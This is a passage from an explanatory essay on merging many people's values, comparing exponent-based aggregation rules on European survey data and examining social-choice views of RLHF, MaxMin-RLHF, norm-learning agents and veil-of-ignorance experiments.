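The norm becomes misaligned because the merged judgements fall as the exponent p rises. The change in priorities alone would not make it misaligned, since combining the judgements from p = 1 with the priorities from p = infinity would give a score of 0.08, which is still positive. The score is also already negative at p = 2, where permissiveness still ranks above religiosity, so religiosity's later rise past permissiveness does not explain the change.

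Here are the scores for both actions under both sets of weights:

| p | Same-sex parenthood, by population | Same-sex parenthood, equal weights | Divorce, by population | Divorce, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | -0.17 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| 2 | -0.03 | -0.13 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| 3 | -0.07 | -0.12 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| infinity | -0.12 | -0.12 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

A norm permitting divorce is aligned in every case, although its score under population weights falls by three-quarters. With equal weights, religiosity scores highest at every exponent and same-sex parenthood is always misaligned. Changing the weights at p = 1 moves the score for same-sex parenthood by 0.28, more than any change in the exponent does. As explained earlier, the weights have no effect at p = ∞, so the two columns show the same scores there.

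The political effect of raising the exponent also depends on how countries are weighted. It lowers the score for same-sex parenthood under population weights and raises it slightly under equal weights, because the consensus moves towards the midpoint between the most extreme countries, starting above it in the first case and below it in the second.

The order of merging and scoring makes little difference here. Lera-Leri and colleagues list the figures for twelve of the countries in their 2024 paper. With equal weights, and the midpoint of each entry at p = infinity, same-sex parenthood scores as follows:

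| p | Merging first | Scoring first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| infinity | -0.14 | -0.13 |

The norm changes status either way. The score at p = 1 is positive for these twelve countries but negative for all 34 with equal weights, because the twelve are mostly in western and northern Europe. The choice of countries can therefore matter as much as the exponent.

Some of these scores are too close to zero to support a firm verdict. A score of -0.03 on a scale from -1 to 1 could easily change sign with a slightly different survey. The scores at infinity are also less definite, because the worst-off rule leaves some judgements undetermined. Using the 2022 consensus for divorce under permissiveness instead of the 2024 one raises the score for divorce from 0.08 to 0.11.

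One survey question was whether homosexual couples are as good parents as other couples, and the other was how far divorce can be justified. Neither was about norms. Someone might doubt that same-sex couples make equally good parents and still think the law should let them adopt, just as people who disapprove of divorce often want it to be legal.

### Comparing decisions instead of values

Abia Alonso and colleagues point out that a consensus value system doesn't guarantee consensus decisions. They propose the principle of minimal decision divergence, which measures the distance between two value systems by how much the resulting decisions would differ. In participatory budgeting, each resident's value system would lead to a set of funded projects, and the software would look for a consensus whose budget is as similar as possible to the residents' own budgets. Nobody has built this yet, and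 the researchers expect it to take more resources to develop and run than a general method.

The principle would solve the website problem. Both residents' value systems approve the website, so a consensus that also approves it has a distance of zero from each.

If the only decision is whether to permit something, each stakeholder's distance from the consensus is either 0 or 1, and raising either number to a power doesn't change it. With equal weights, every finite exponent therefore gives the same result as a majority vote. With an infinite exponent, the worst-off rule produces a tie unless everyone agrees, because the largest distance is 1 whichever side wins. Leximin breaks the tie in favour of the majority, because that leaves fewer people at a distance of 1.

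Suppose the decision for the five stakeholders with grades of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9 depends only on which value ranks first. Four would choose B, so the consensus has to rank B first. Any grade below 0.5 does this equally well. The midpoint of 0.55, which the worst-off rule chose before, would give those four the wrong decision.

For same-sex parenthood in Europe, the result under this principle no longer depends on the exponent, but it probably still depends on the weights. With equal weights, at least 18 of the 34 countries would reject the norm, assuming that religious citizens are the less approving group in every country, as they are in all twelve listed. With population weights, the norm would probably pass, because same-sex parenthood scores 0.187 or higher under permissiveness in countries with at least half the population.

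When a decision has several parts, such as a budget or a whole set of norms, distances can take more than two values and the exponent matters again. Someone also has to decide how to measure the difference between two decisions. Suppose the adopted budget matches a wheelchair user's ideal budget except that it leaves out a cheap ramp to the library. The two budgets are very close in euros or in number of projects, but the wheelchair user still can't get into the library.

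A yes-or-no measure also ignores how strongly a value system supports a decision. Based on the scores above, the Czech Republic (0.07) and the Netherlands (0.44) would count equally as supporting the same-sex parenthood norm. Ignoring strength helps if the scores are unreliable, as they may well be here, but it discards the information that the worst-off rule was meant to use.

### Which minority the rule protects

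Lera-Leri and colleagues describe a high exponent as a way to include the minority. In the European data, the minority consists of countries whose answers are far from the rest, not the people whom the norm affects. A same-sex couple in Georgia belongs to a minority in the ordinary sense, but counts only as a tiny part of Georgia's average. When the exponent rises under population weights, the consensus moves towards countries like Georgia and away from what such a couple would want.

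The result would be different if a 35th stakeholder represented same-sex couples and judged same-sex parenthood at 1 under both values. At p = infinity, the midpoint under permissiveness would rise from about -0.08 to 0.075, halfway between Azerbaijan's -0.85 and the new stakeholder's 1. The midpoint under religiosity would be at least 0, because no judgement is below -1. A norm permitting same-sex parenthood would therefore become aligned. At p = 1 with equal weights, one more stakeholder would hardly move the median. So the worst-off rule can protect the people affected, but only if the list of stakeholders includes them.

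A single score for the whole group would hide most of this. Permitting same-sex parenthood scores 0.11 for Europe at p = 1 with population weights, but -0.70 under Georgia's own value system and 0.44 under that of the Netherlands. Ajmeri and colleagues call for separate measures of misalignment for individuals and for groups, with the group measures taking account of minority and majority values. They consider this an unsolved problem because existing measures mostly track compliance with norms and the resources needed to enforce them. Reporting every individual score would at least show whose values a norm conflicts with, whichever exponent the group uses.

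### Agents that learn to help the worst-off

A worst-off rule can compare people's well-being instead of their values. Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2024), in *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, built software agents, called RAWL·E agents, that apply such a rule while learning norms. Four agents live on a grid, where they gather berries and eat them or throw them to one another. Their health declines at every step, and an agent dies when its health reaches zero. In one scenario, each agent has its own allotment, and some allotments grow more berries than others. In the other, tall agents can see only the berries in trees and short agents only those on the ground.

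The agents learn by trial and error from rewards. A RAWL·E agent gets an extra 0.4 if its action improves the well-being of whichever agent is worst off, and loses 0.4 if it could have done so but didn't. Well-being is the number of days an agent has left to live, given its health and its berries. A behaviour counts as a norm once 90% of the agents have adopted it. One norm that emerged was to throw a berry when one's own health is high and a neighbour is doing badly.

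Woodgate and colleagues compared these agents with others that had no such principle but still earned a reward for throwing berries. They ran each society 2,000 times, for up to 50 steps. The averages in the allotment scenario were:

| | Without the principle | RAWL·E |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest well-being | 7.18 | 10.82 |
| Total well-being | 51.50 | 59.80 |
| Inequality of well-being (0 is perfect equality) | 0.20 | 0.10 |
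| Fewest berries eaten by any agent | 3.79 | 4.50 |
| Steps survived | 47.36 | 48.19 |

The worst-off agent did much better, and total well-being also rose. The difference in berries eaten wasn't statistically significant, and the difference in survival was negligible.

The rewards explain much of this. An ordinary agent gets 1.0 for eating a berry and 0.5 for throwing one. A RAWL·E agent that could help the worst-off agent gets 0.9 for throwing (0.5 plus 0.4) and 0.4 for eating (0.8 minus 0.4), so it isn't surprising that these agents learned to throw berries. Still, the experiment shows that a fairly small reward can produce a norm of sharing without a central authority, and that sharing doesn't lower the total in this setting.

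The comparison doesn't show that a worst-off principle works better than a sum, because none of its societies had agents that tried to raise total well-being. Such agents might have learned to share too. The gains also don't carry over to merging value systems. Moving a berry from a healthy agent to a hungry one may benefit the group as a whole, because the berry can be worth more to the hungry agent. But moving a single consensus grade between two extreme stakeholders only brings it closer to one by taking it further from the other.

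The RAWL·E agents are closer to Rawls than the rule for merging value systems is in one respect, because the worst-off agent really is badly off. But each agent takes a principle that Rawls reserved for a society's basic institutions and applies it to every berry.

Woodgate (2025), in *Ethical Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, describes a later berry-gathering experiment with agents that combine several ethical principles. Societies of these agents did better on fairness and sustainability than societies that followed a single principle. Woodgate also found that different ways of combining principles may suit different situations, so a designer who uses several principles still has to decide how to combine them.

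## The same choice in training language models

Companies that train language models also merge many people's values, though few describe it that way. They show annotators a question with two possible answers and ask which is better. A second program, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score that predicts the annotators' choices. The companies then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for straying too far from its original behaviour. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

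If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted chance that an annotator prefers A is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, an annotator has a 50% chance of preferring either one. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scored answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. The formula treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise. When annotators actually want different things, the reward model still gives each answer a single score, so training merges their preferences.

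### The rule inside pooled comparisons

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this merging rule is the Borda count, an old voting rule, when data is unlimited and the reward model can score every answer separately. The scores then rank answers by how often each would beat a randomly drawn alternative. This favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers with devoted supporters and fierce opponents.

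The Borda count isn't the same as adding up welfare. Suppose 60 annotators slightly prefer A and 40 strongly prefer B. If everyone always picks their favourite, A wins 60% of the comparisons, however much more the 40 have at stake. If people sometimes pick the answer they like less, but do so less often when they feel strongly, the data reflects some of that strength. But the formula compresses large differences, so doubling an answer's lead from 2 to 4 only raises its chance of being picked from 88% to 98%. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) explains that the average of people's rewards can't be learned from anonymous comparisons.

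The Borda count also depends on which other answers are in the data. Suppose 80% of annotators like a short answer best, a detailed one second and a clumsy rewording of the detailed one least. The other 20% like the detailed answer best, then the rewording, then the short one. The short answer wins 80% of its comparisons and the detailed one wins 60%. If the data contain five clumsy rewordings instead of one, the short answer still wins 80%, but the detailed one wins 87% and ranks first, even though no annotator's preferences have changed. Language models often produce such near-duplicates.

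Many developers also replace each set of conflicting choices with the majority's choice before training. According to Halpern and colleagues, the scores then rank answers by how many head-to-head majority votes they win. The short answer would still rank first, but a minority of 49% would have no more influence than a minority of 1%.

### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, proposed a worst-off rule for this kind of training. Their method looks for the language model π that solves

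$$\max_{\pi} \; \min_{u} \; F_u(\pi)$$

where $F_u(\pi)$ is the average reward that group u gets from the model's answers. A penalty for straying from the original model applies here too.

The method first sorts annotators into groups. It assigns each person to whichever of several reward models best predicts that person's choices, refits each reward model to its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Then, at each training step, it finds the group with the lowest reward and adjusts the language model to raise that group's reward.

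In a small experiment with GPT-2, 80% of the simulated annotators wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Ordinary pooled training produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. Compromise was easy in this case because a review can easily be both.

A larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 playing the annotators. The win rates show how often GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, chose the trained model's answer over the original model's:

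| Training | Reward model's accuracy, majority | Reward model's accuracy, minority | Win rate, majority | Win rate, minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, groups equal in size | 67% | 70% | 56% | 52% |
| Pooled, 2 to 1 | 73% | 49% | 58% | 44% |
| Pooled, 10 to 1 | 72% | 42% | 55% | 45% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | – | – | 57.5% | 60% |

At 10 to 1, the pooled reward model predicted the minority's choices less accurately than chance. The evidence for MaxMin-RLHF is weaker. Chakraborty and colleagues seem to have trained it on groups of equal size, so the fair comparison is with the first row, where the minority's win rate was 8 points lower. With only 50 test questions, that gap could be due to chance. Both groups also preferred the new model to the original, so the experiment doesn't show the downside of the worst-off rule when one group can gain only if the other loses.

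*MPO* (2025) shows that MaxMin-RLHF generalises the weighted-sum approach, with the weights chosen to make the total as low as possible. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) proves that training for the average can sacrifice a small group that is hard to satisfy, while training for the minimum has to account for it. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) applies welfare objectives to the earlier decision of whose feedback to collect. But *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes part of the work linking such methods to social choice as not yet settled practice.

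### What one comparison per person can't reveal

Applying a worst-off rule requires knowing how gains and losses are distributed across people, and the usual data don't contain this. Halpern and colleagues report that one comparison per person isn't enough to distinguish a population that is indifferent between two answers from one split by strong, opposite preferences, because each answer wins half the time in both cases.

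Suppose two towns want an assistant that answers questions about local affairs. It can give a plain answer, one full of jokes or one that takes a political side. The plain answer is worth 2 to everybody. The first town is split over politics and doesn't care about jokes, and the second is the other way round:

| | Joking answer | Partisan answer | Lowest value, joking | Lowest value, partisan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
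| Town split over politics | 2 for everyone | 3 for half, 1 for half | 2 | 1 |
| Town split over jokes | 3 for half, 1 for half | 2 for everyone | 1 | 2 |

The worst-off rule ranks the joking answer above the partisan one in the first town and below it in the second. The Nash product gives the same rankings, because 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1. But if people toss a coin when they are indifferent, every comparison between two of the three answers comes out 50–50 in both towns, so a developer couldn't tell from any amount of this data which town it came from. A developer who only wants the highest average doesn't need to know, since every answer averages 2.

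Asking the same people again solves this. If each resident compares the joking answer with the plain one twice, half of the first town will contradict themselves and nobody in the second town will. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) turn this into a general measure by taking the rate at which two different people disagree and subtracting the rate at which one person disagrees with themselves. The difference, which is half of what they call persistent disagreement, is 0 in the first town and 0.5 in the second.

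A 50–50 result may also come from people who would have chosen "neither" if the form had allowed it. Developers can detect this by adding the option, but not by repeating the question. In simulations by Saravanan and colleagues, developers needed both repeated questions and a "neither" option to tell reliably whether to treat a disagreement as noise, give different people different answers, or ask more questions.

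Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, prove a related result for a model in which each person's utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features. One comparison per person is enough to find the answer with the highest average utility, but not to learn how widely utilities are spread. Either two comparisons per person or one graded comparison, in which people respond only if their preference is strong, is enough to recover the whole distribution of preferences.

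One comparison is enough to learn the average under two assumptions that Ge and colleagues make. They give everyone's weights the same overall length, so nobody cares more than anybody else in total, and they let the developer ask about any combination of features. This result is consistent with the claim that average rewards can't be learned from anonymous comparisons, because the first assumption supplies what the data lack, a way to compare how much different people care.

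Even with richer questions, an egalitarian rule such as leximin still needs welfare levels that can be compared across people, but choices between answers reveal only differences in welfare between those answers. The example assumed that a plain answer is worth 2 to everyone, and MaxMin-RLHF has to assume that one group's rewards can be compared with another's.

### Statements for the least satisfied participant

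Written opinions contain much more information than a choice between two answers. In *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, Blair and Larson (2025) used them to write group statements under a worst-off rule. They took three issues and participants' opinions on them from the Habermas Machine dataset. The Habermas Machine is a system that drafts group statements and refines them through participants' critiques and votes.

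The software used a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to represent each participant, giving it that person's opinion as input. The software built the statement a few letters or a word at a time, trying to maximise the lowest probability that the model gave the text across all participants. One version, beam search, kept the four best unfinished statements at every step. Another, lookahead, tried short continuations before choosing the next piece.

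Blair and Larson measured the results by perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text predictable. They recorded the highest perplexity among the stand-ins for each statement and averaged it over the three issues:

| Method | Perplexity for the least satisfied stand-in |
|---|---|
| Beam search | 2.87 |
| Lookahead | 4.18 |
| Best of four complete drafts | 6.35 |
| Habermas Machine procedure, run with Llama | 9.67 |
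| Original Habermas Machine statement | 15.69 |

Beam search did best on all three issues, but it searched for statements that score well on this measure, and the Habermas Machine didn't. The last row also comes from a different language model, so Llama may assign its statements low probabilities because of their style.

No participant rated the new statements. In a separate test with 42 people's opinions on abortion, Blair and Larson found that a statement's likelihood predicted people's ratings only weakly, though better when the model had read more of the opinion. A bland statement can also be likely for everybody. The experiment shows that software can try to satisfy the worst-off participant as it writes, but without a method that maximises average satisfaction for comparison, it can't show what the other participants give up.

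### Four policies on four data sets

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) compared an average with other objectives in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. They estimated each person's preferences from that person's choices, then calculated how well different policies would serve everyone. A policy that chooses at random between the two options counts as zero welfare, so anyone with negative welfare would be better off with random choice.

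They studied a policy that maximises total welfare, ordinary pooled training, a policy that in effect follows a randomly drawn person, and policies that maximise the total while guaranteeing everyone a minimum. They also proved that pooled training has the same average effect on people's welfare as drawing an annotator at random for each question and copying that person's choice. This is consistent with the Borda result, because the Borda count describes how the scores rank answers, while the new result describes a model that chooses between answers with the probabilities its scores imply.

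Following a random person gives nobody a reason to misreport, but it cost a good deal of welfare compared with the highest possible total:

| What people chose between | Welfare lost |
|---|---|
| Two patients who need a kidney | 15.7% |
| Two answers from a language model | 26.0% |
| Two recipients for donated food | 31.0% |
| Two groups of characters in a trolley problem | 41.8% |

The loss was smallest where majorities were largest. If annotators choose consistently and all answer equally often, pooled training loses the same amount.

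The data on model answers cover 2,387 annotators. The policy with the highest total welfare, pooled training and the random-person policy each left some annotators with welfare below zero. Setting a minimum removed these cases but lowered average welfare, and lowered it more as the minimum approached zero. A small number of people accounted for most of this loss. As in the extreme stakeholder problem, removing one of them from the calculation would have left everyone else better off.

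Setting the minimum as high as possible gives priority to the worst-off, as the worst-off rule does. In a large group, this may mean choosing at random, because the worst-off rule selects random choice if every other policy puts at least one person below zero. The Dutch consultation ended in much the same way, with all five values tied.

The totals also depend on a debatable measure of how much people care. Wojtowicz and colleagues infer stronger preferences from more consistent choices, so a careful annotator can count for more than a hasty one who cares just as much.

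### What the data leave open

All of these egalitarian methods require more information about each person than one comparison provides. MaxMin-RLHF needs a record of which choices came from the same annotator. Blair and Larson needed written opinions, and Wojtowicz and colleagues left out annotators of model answers who had given fewer than 20 responses. Yet Ge and colleagues note that developers typically collect comparisons without annotator identifiers, so one person who answers hundreds of questions looks the same in the data as hundreds of people who answer one each. A developer with only such data can't apply a worst-off rule. Whoever designs the feedback form can therefore settle the choice of rule before anyone has argued for it, perhaps just by not recording who gave each answer.

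## Which rule people choose when asked

The people whose values go into a merger could also help choose the merging rule. Researchers have not, in any study found so far, asked people to pick p for value systems, but they have asked about similar choices involving income, help from an AI assistant and public health services. Most participants wanted some protection for the worst-off, but few chose absolute priority when a milder option was available.

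### Income without knowing your place

In the 1980s Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer tested whether people who don't know their place in society would side with Rawls or with Harsanyi. *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice* (Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey, 1987) reported the first results. *Choosing Justice* (Frohlich and Oppenheimer, 1992) gives the full results, from 98 experiments with five students each in Canada, the United States and Poland.

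Participants studied four ways of distributing income and took a test on them. In most versions they then practised by choosing a principle and drawing lots for an income class, with $1 in cash for every $10,000 of annual income. Finally the group discussed the principles, for about 25 minutes on average, and usually had to reach a unanimous decision by secret ballot. Their choice determined which income distributions the researchers could use to pay them, and each member got a random place in one. The 81 groups that chose a principle decided as follows:

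| Principle | Groups |
|---|---|
| Maximise average income, with a guaranteed floor | 63 |
| Maximise average income | 10 |
| Maximise average income, with a limit on the gap between rich and poor | 7 |
| Maximise the lowest income | 1 |

Seven other groups, all in Warsaw, reached no agreement. The researchers there called the vote after five minutes, while groups elsewhere could keep talking.

So Harsanyi's principle did poorly and Rawls's did worse. Rawls later accepted that an average with a guaranteed minimum was a reasonable conception of justice, though he still preferred his own. But a floor can be close to either principle, depending on its level. One practice problem offered four distributions. The averages below assume that 5% of people are in the highest of five income classes, followed by 10%, 50%, 25% and 10%:

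| Distribution | Highest income | Lowest income | Average income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $32,000 | $12,000 | $20,750 |
| 2 | $28,000 | $13,000 | $19,150 |
| 3 | $31,000 | $14,000 | $19,850 |
| 4 | $21,000 | $15,000 | $18,050 |

Any floor up to $12,000 selects the first distribution, which also has the highest average. Only a floor above $14,000 selects the fourth, which maximin would choose. The North American groups set floors of about $10,900 on average, close to the $10,000 that the researchers treated as a poverty line. Such a floor selects the same distribution here as maximising the average, but it would have changed the choice in a harsher problem, where maximising the average left the lowest class with $6,000. These groups were insuring against poverty, a much weaker commitment than giving the poorest priority at every level of income. The Polish groups set much higher floors, averaging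 about $19,700.

To test whether the design affected the income floors groups chose, Frohlich and Oppenheimer widened the range of incomes in the practice rounds, gave participants a $40 credit and had them divide losses instead of gains, and removed every mention of justice from the instructions. None of these changes significantly affected the floors, although each comparison had only three to seven groups per version. Participants' backgrounds didn't predict which principle their group chose. Their attitudes to redistribution and the country they were in accounted for more than half of the variation in the floors.

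Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, repeated the experiment with language models in place of students. The AI agents took turns to speak, kept a short memory of the discussion and received symbolic payments. The researchers compared them with 34 of the original human groups, and then varied the models and the language of the agents' instructions:

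| Groups | Average with a floor | Lowest income maximised | Another principle | No agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans (34) | 23 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| AI agents, main comparison (33) | 29 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Chinese models (33) | 15 | 14 | 0 | 4 |
| US models (33) | 21 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| English (34) | 30 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Mandarin (34) | 27 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Spanish (34) | 17 | 0 | 2 | 15 |

Nearly half of the groups built on Chinese models chose Rawls's principle, which only one human group had done. Even where the agents agreed with the students, their agreement adds little support for a floor, because language models learn from text that includes Rawls, his critics and probably accounts of this experiment.

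### Who an AI assistant should help

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, asked 2,508 people to choose a principle for an AI assistant. Each participant would harvest trees in one of four fields, some with more trees than others, and earn a bonus for every tree. The assistant could either help the players in the poorer fields or collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping those in the richer ones. Half of the participants knew their field when they chose, and the other half chose behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their field.

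In four of the five studies, people behind the veil were significantly more likely to choose help for the disadvantaged:

| Study | Participants | What was different | Odds of choosing the disadvantaged, veil relative to no veil |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Basic version | 9.3 times |
| 2 | 890 | Larger repeat | 2.6 times |
| 3 | 891 | Players moved a figure around in real time | 2.2 times |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the other players were bots | 4.5 times |
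| 5 | 235 | Labels read only "Principle A" and "Principle B" | No significant difference |

*How can we build human values into AI?* (Gabriel and McKee, 2023), a summary by two of the researchers, includes a chart in which almost three-quarters of the people behind the veil chose to help the disadvantaged. The chart's description gives two inconsistent figures for the people who knew their field, almost a quarter and about half of the other group's share.

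After the harvest, the researchers gave everyone a new field and asked whether they would choose the same principle again. The most informative answers came from people who had benefited from their principle and would now lose from it. In the second study, among those who had chosen to help the disadvantaged, 66% stood by the choice if they had made it behind the veil, and 30% if they had known their field. Among those who had chosen the largest harvest, the figures were 29% and 33%. In the fourth and fifth studies, the veil made no significant difference to whether people kept to their principle.

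Weidinger and colleagues take this as support for Rawls's idea that people continue to endorse what they chose impartially. At least part of the gap has a simpler explanation. People who knew they had a poor field had a selfish reason to ask for help for poor fields, so many of those who did would drop that choice once their luck changed. Those who chose it behind the veil had no such reason, and they might have been just as steadfast without the veil. The second round was also hypothetical, so nobody lost money by sticking to a principle.

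The researchers also asked participants to explain their choices. In the first study, whether someone mentioned fairness accounted for 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while attitudes to risk accounted for only 6.5%. This comparison probably exaggerates the role of fairness, because participants gave their reasons after choosing, and "it was fairer" is a natural way to explain a decision to help the disadvantaged. The veil also had an effect when the other players were bots, which is odd if fairness was the motive, because nobody can be unfair to a bot.

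In the fifth study, participants saw the same bar charts of who would get what, but without the phrase "most disadvantaged" the veil no longer made a significant difference, so its effect may depend on the wording. All five studies offered only two principles, so they can't show whether people would have preferred a guaranteed minimum.

### The best compromise between three groups

Moore and colleagues asked a question closer to merging. They told US adults that a health department was considering three proposals, each with different benefits for three groups of equal size, and asked which was the best compromise. In this example, the benefits are dollars saved per medical visit:

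| Proposal | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51 | 1 | 1 | 53 | 51 | 1 |
| Two | 1 | 101 | 101 | 203 | 10,201 | 1 |
| Three | 51 | 51 | 51 | 153 | 132,651 | 51 |

The utilitarian sum selects the second proposal, and the Nash product, which multiplies the benefits, selects the third. The main test used 18 scenarios in which these two rules disagreed. Participants who saw only the numbers chose the product's proposal 54% of the time and the sum's 17%. Participants who also saw charts chose the product's proposal 67–76% of the time and the sum's 11–18%. They favored the product's proposal even when the chart was designed to make the sum easy to see.

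People seem to have needed the charts. In scenarios where the two rules agreed, people who saw only the numbers chose the recommended proposal 42% of the time, compared with 33% expected from guessing. People who saw charts chose it 64–76% of the time.

Moore and colleagues conclude that people prefer the product to the sum, but their main scenarios can't distinguish the Nash product from leximin. Every benefit in them was 1, 51 or 101, and with three equal groups the two rules always rank such proposals the same way. Raising one group from 1 to 51 multiplies the product by 51, which outweighs anything the others could gain by going from 51 to 101. Participants who chose the product's proposal could therefore have been following leximin. A second set of scenarios, with benefits anywhere from 1 to 101, can distinguish the two rules. The researchers do report a strong preference for the product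 over the plain minimum, and they cite an experiment by J. P. Bruner in which people preferred maximising the total to maximising the minimum.

Here too, which proposal has the larger product depends on the zero point. If every group in the example already had a benefit of 50, the second proposal would leave them with 51, 151 and 151. The third would leave them with 101 each, which gives a smaller product. Few participants can have been multiplying in their heads, and many may just have disliked a proposal that gave one group almost nothing.

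The sum and the product seldom disagree in some data, and often in others:

| Data | Cases in which sum and product disagree |
|---|---|
| Scenarios with benefits of 1, 51 or 101 | 0.8% |
| Scenarios with benefits from 1 to 101 | 17% |
| Value Kaleidoscope, values for and against actions in everyday dilemmas | 15% |
| NLPositionality | 1.0% |
| Moral Machine, dilemmas for driverless cars | 0.7% |

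The 15% figure is the most relevant to merging value systems, but for that figure the researchers only calculated what each rule would recommend. They didn't ask anyone which recommendation was better.

### How the answers compare

The headline results of these experiments are more consistent than they look. The students' floor, the help for poorer fields and the Nash product all protect people from ending up with very little. The experiments differ mainly in the other options they offered, so a person could consistently choose all three.

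There is much less agreement on how strong the protection should be. Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025), in *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, gave 300 UK adults gambles between better and worse lives, for themselves and for society. Most were more averse to inequality in society than to risk in their own lives, whatever their politics. Layard and Oparina compared these results with answers from people they had asked directly how much each step up the life satisfaction scale mattered. If raising someone's life satisfaction from 2 to 4 is worth 100, the people they asked valued a rise from 8 to 10 at more than 50, while the gambles imply a value between about 2 and 13. As with the Finnish questions about income, the answers differ several-fold depending on how people are asked.

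People's aversion to inequality also varies with their own position. Among Layard and Oparina's respondents, those who rated their lives at 10 had an inequality-aversion exponent of 0.14, while those at 7 or below were close to 0.5. A veil of ignorance is meant to remove this kind of bias.

None of these tasks involves merging moral views, where someone can be far from the consensus without being badly off. The experiments also hid only participants' income class or field from them. To hide people's positions when merging value systems, researchers would have to hide people's own moral convictions from them, which they cannot do in a laboratory.

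As a partial substitute, residents could choose a merging rule before they learn how their views compare with their neighbours'. The researchers could show them how each rule affects the nearest, the typical and the furthest resident, then ask again once they know which of these they are. Another option is to infer the rule from past decisions instead of asking residents. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (2024) studies how to infer an exponent of this kind in that way. This would show which rule a city has been following, but not whether its residents approve of it.

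### What popular choice can justify

Frohlich and Oppenheimer believe that experiments like theirs can help justify a principle. Rawls and Harsanyi each imagined what impartial people would choose and came to different conclusions, which suggests that one person's imagination isn't enough. A group of real people draws on more experience. If groups with very different backgrounds choose the same principle when nobody can favour themselves, impartial reasoning is a plausible explanation.

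The researchers checked whether a uniform sample or the procedure itself could explain the result. The Polish and North American students differed considerably in age, finances and attitudes, so the sample wasn't uniform in those respects. Groups also tended to choose what their members had preferred beforehand, so the procedure hadn't forced the result. But all the participants were students, and all of them started from the same four principles, of which the floor looks like the moderate one, so their agreement could still reflect a shared bias.

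Others object that such results only show what people believe. Deck and colleagues warn against inferring what ought to be from what people think, and against treating agreement with a human consensus as proof that an AI system is ethically sound. Majorities have endorsed terrible things. Weidinger and colleagues accept that their data can't settle which principles are right, but they think choices that people make impartially and later stand by deserve more authority than others.

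Experiments count most against arguments that predict what people would choose. Rawls's argument for the difference principle is partly of this kind, so it is awkward for him that only 1 group in 81 chose it. He can reply that his choosers are deciding their whole lives' prospects without knowing the odds, while the students were dividing a few dollars. That reply is fair, but it also means that no affordable experiment could confirm his prediction. The results are less of a threat to someone who defends the worst-off rule by appealing to the strength of individual complaints, because that argument doesn't depend on how many people would vote for the rule.

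Popular choice can also matter as consent. If a city's residents choose a merging rule for their own budget, they have given the city some authority to use it, even if philosophers could show that another rule is better. Students in Manitoba can't give that authority on behalf of residents in Súdwest-Fryslân. Consent also counts for less if people's choice depends on whether an option is labelled "most disadvantaged" or "Principle A", because then whoever writes the question strongly influences the result.

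Even if the vote is well designed, anyone who asks the public to set p must first decide how to combine the answers. Layard and Oparina report an exponent of 0.48 based on the median answer, in line with the idea that the median voter should decide. Averaging the same answers gives 0.62.

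## Who should set the parameter

Merging software can't run until someone enters a value for p. In nearly all published methods, the system's designer or an official at the authority that commissioned it chooses the value. Some researchers would rather ask the stakeholders for their views on p, or let each stakeholder keep a separate p. A citizens' panel, a legislature or a regulator could also set p.

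### The designer or the commissioning authority

Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that designers cannot avoid making some moral choices. Before software can combine people's moral views, somebody must decide whose views count, how to find out what those views are and how to combine them. Baum says these questions "cannot be delegated to the process", because the initial design determines how the process would answer them. If Baum is right, designers who build software to follow society's views still have to do ethics themselves.

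An elected council has a further claim to choose p, since residents can vote it out. A software company lacks this claim and may choose p without anyone noticing. Zilberstein and colleagues averaged their respondents' priorities for heart transplants and mentioned in a single sentence that other merging rules were possible. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues criticised earlier methods because stakeholders can't reject the consensus, and their own method lets people limit how far they will move. But the method still adds up squared distances within each group, so the researchers have in effect set p at 2 for everybody.

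The guidelines that Lera-Leri and colleagues published in 2024 at least make the choice visible. A "decision-maker" who follows them first plots how far the consensus at each p lies from the results of the sum rule and the worst-off rule. The decision-maker then marks the range of p in which both parts of the value system lean the same way, and weighs the rise in the average distance against the fall in the largest distance before choosing p.

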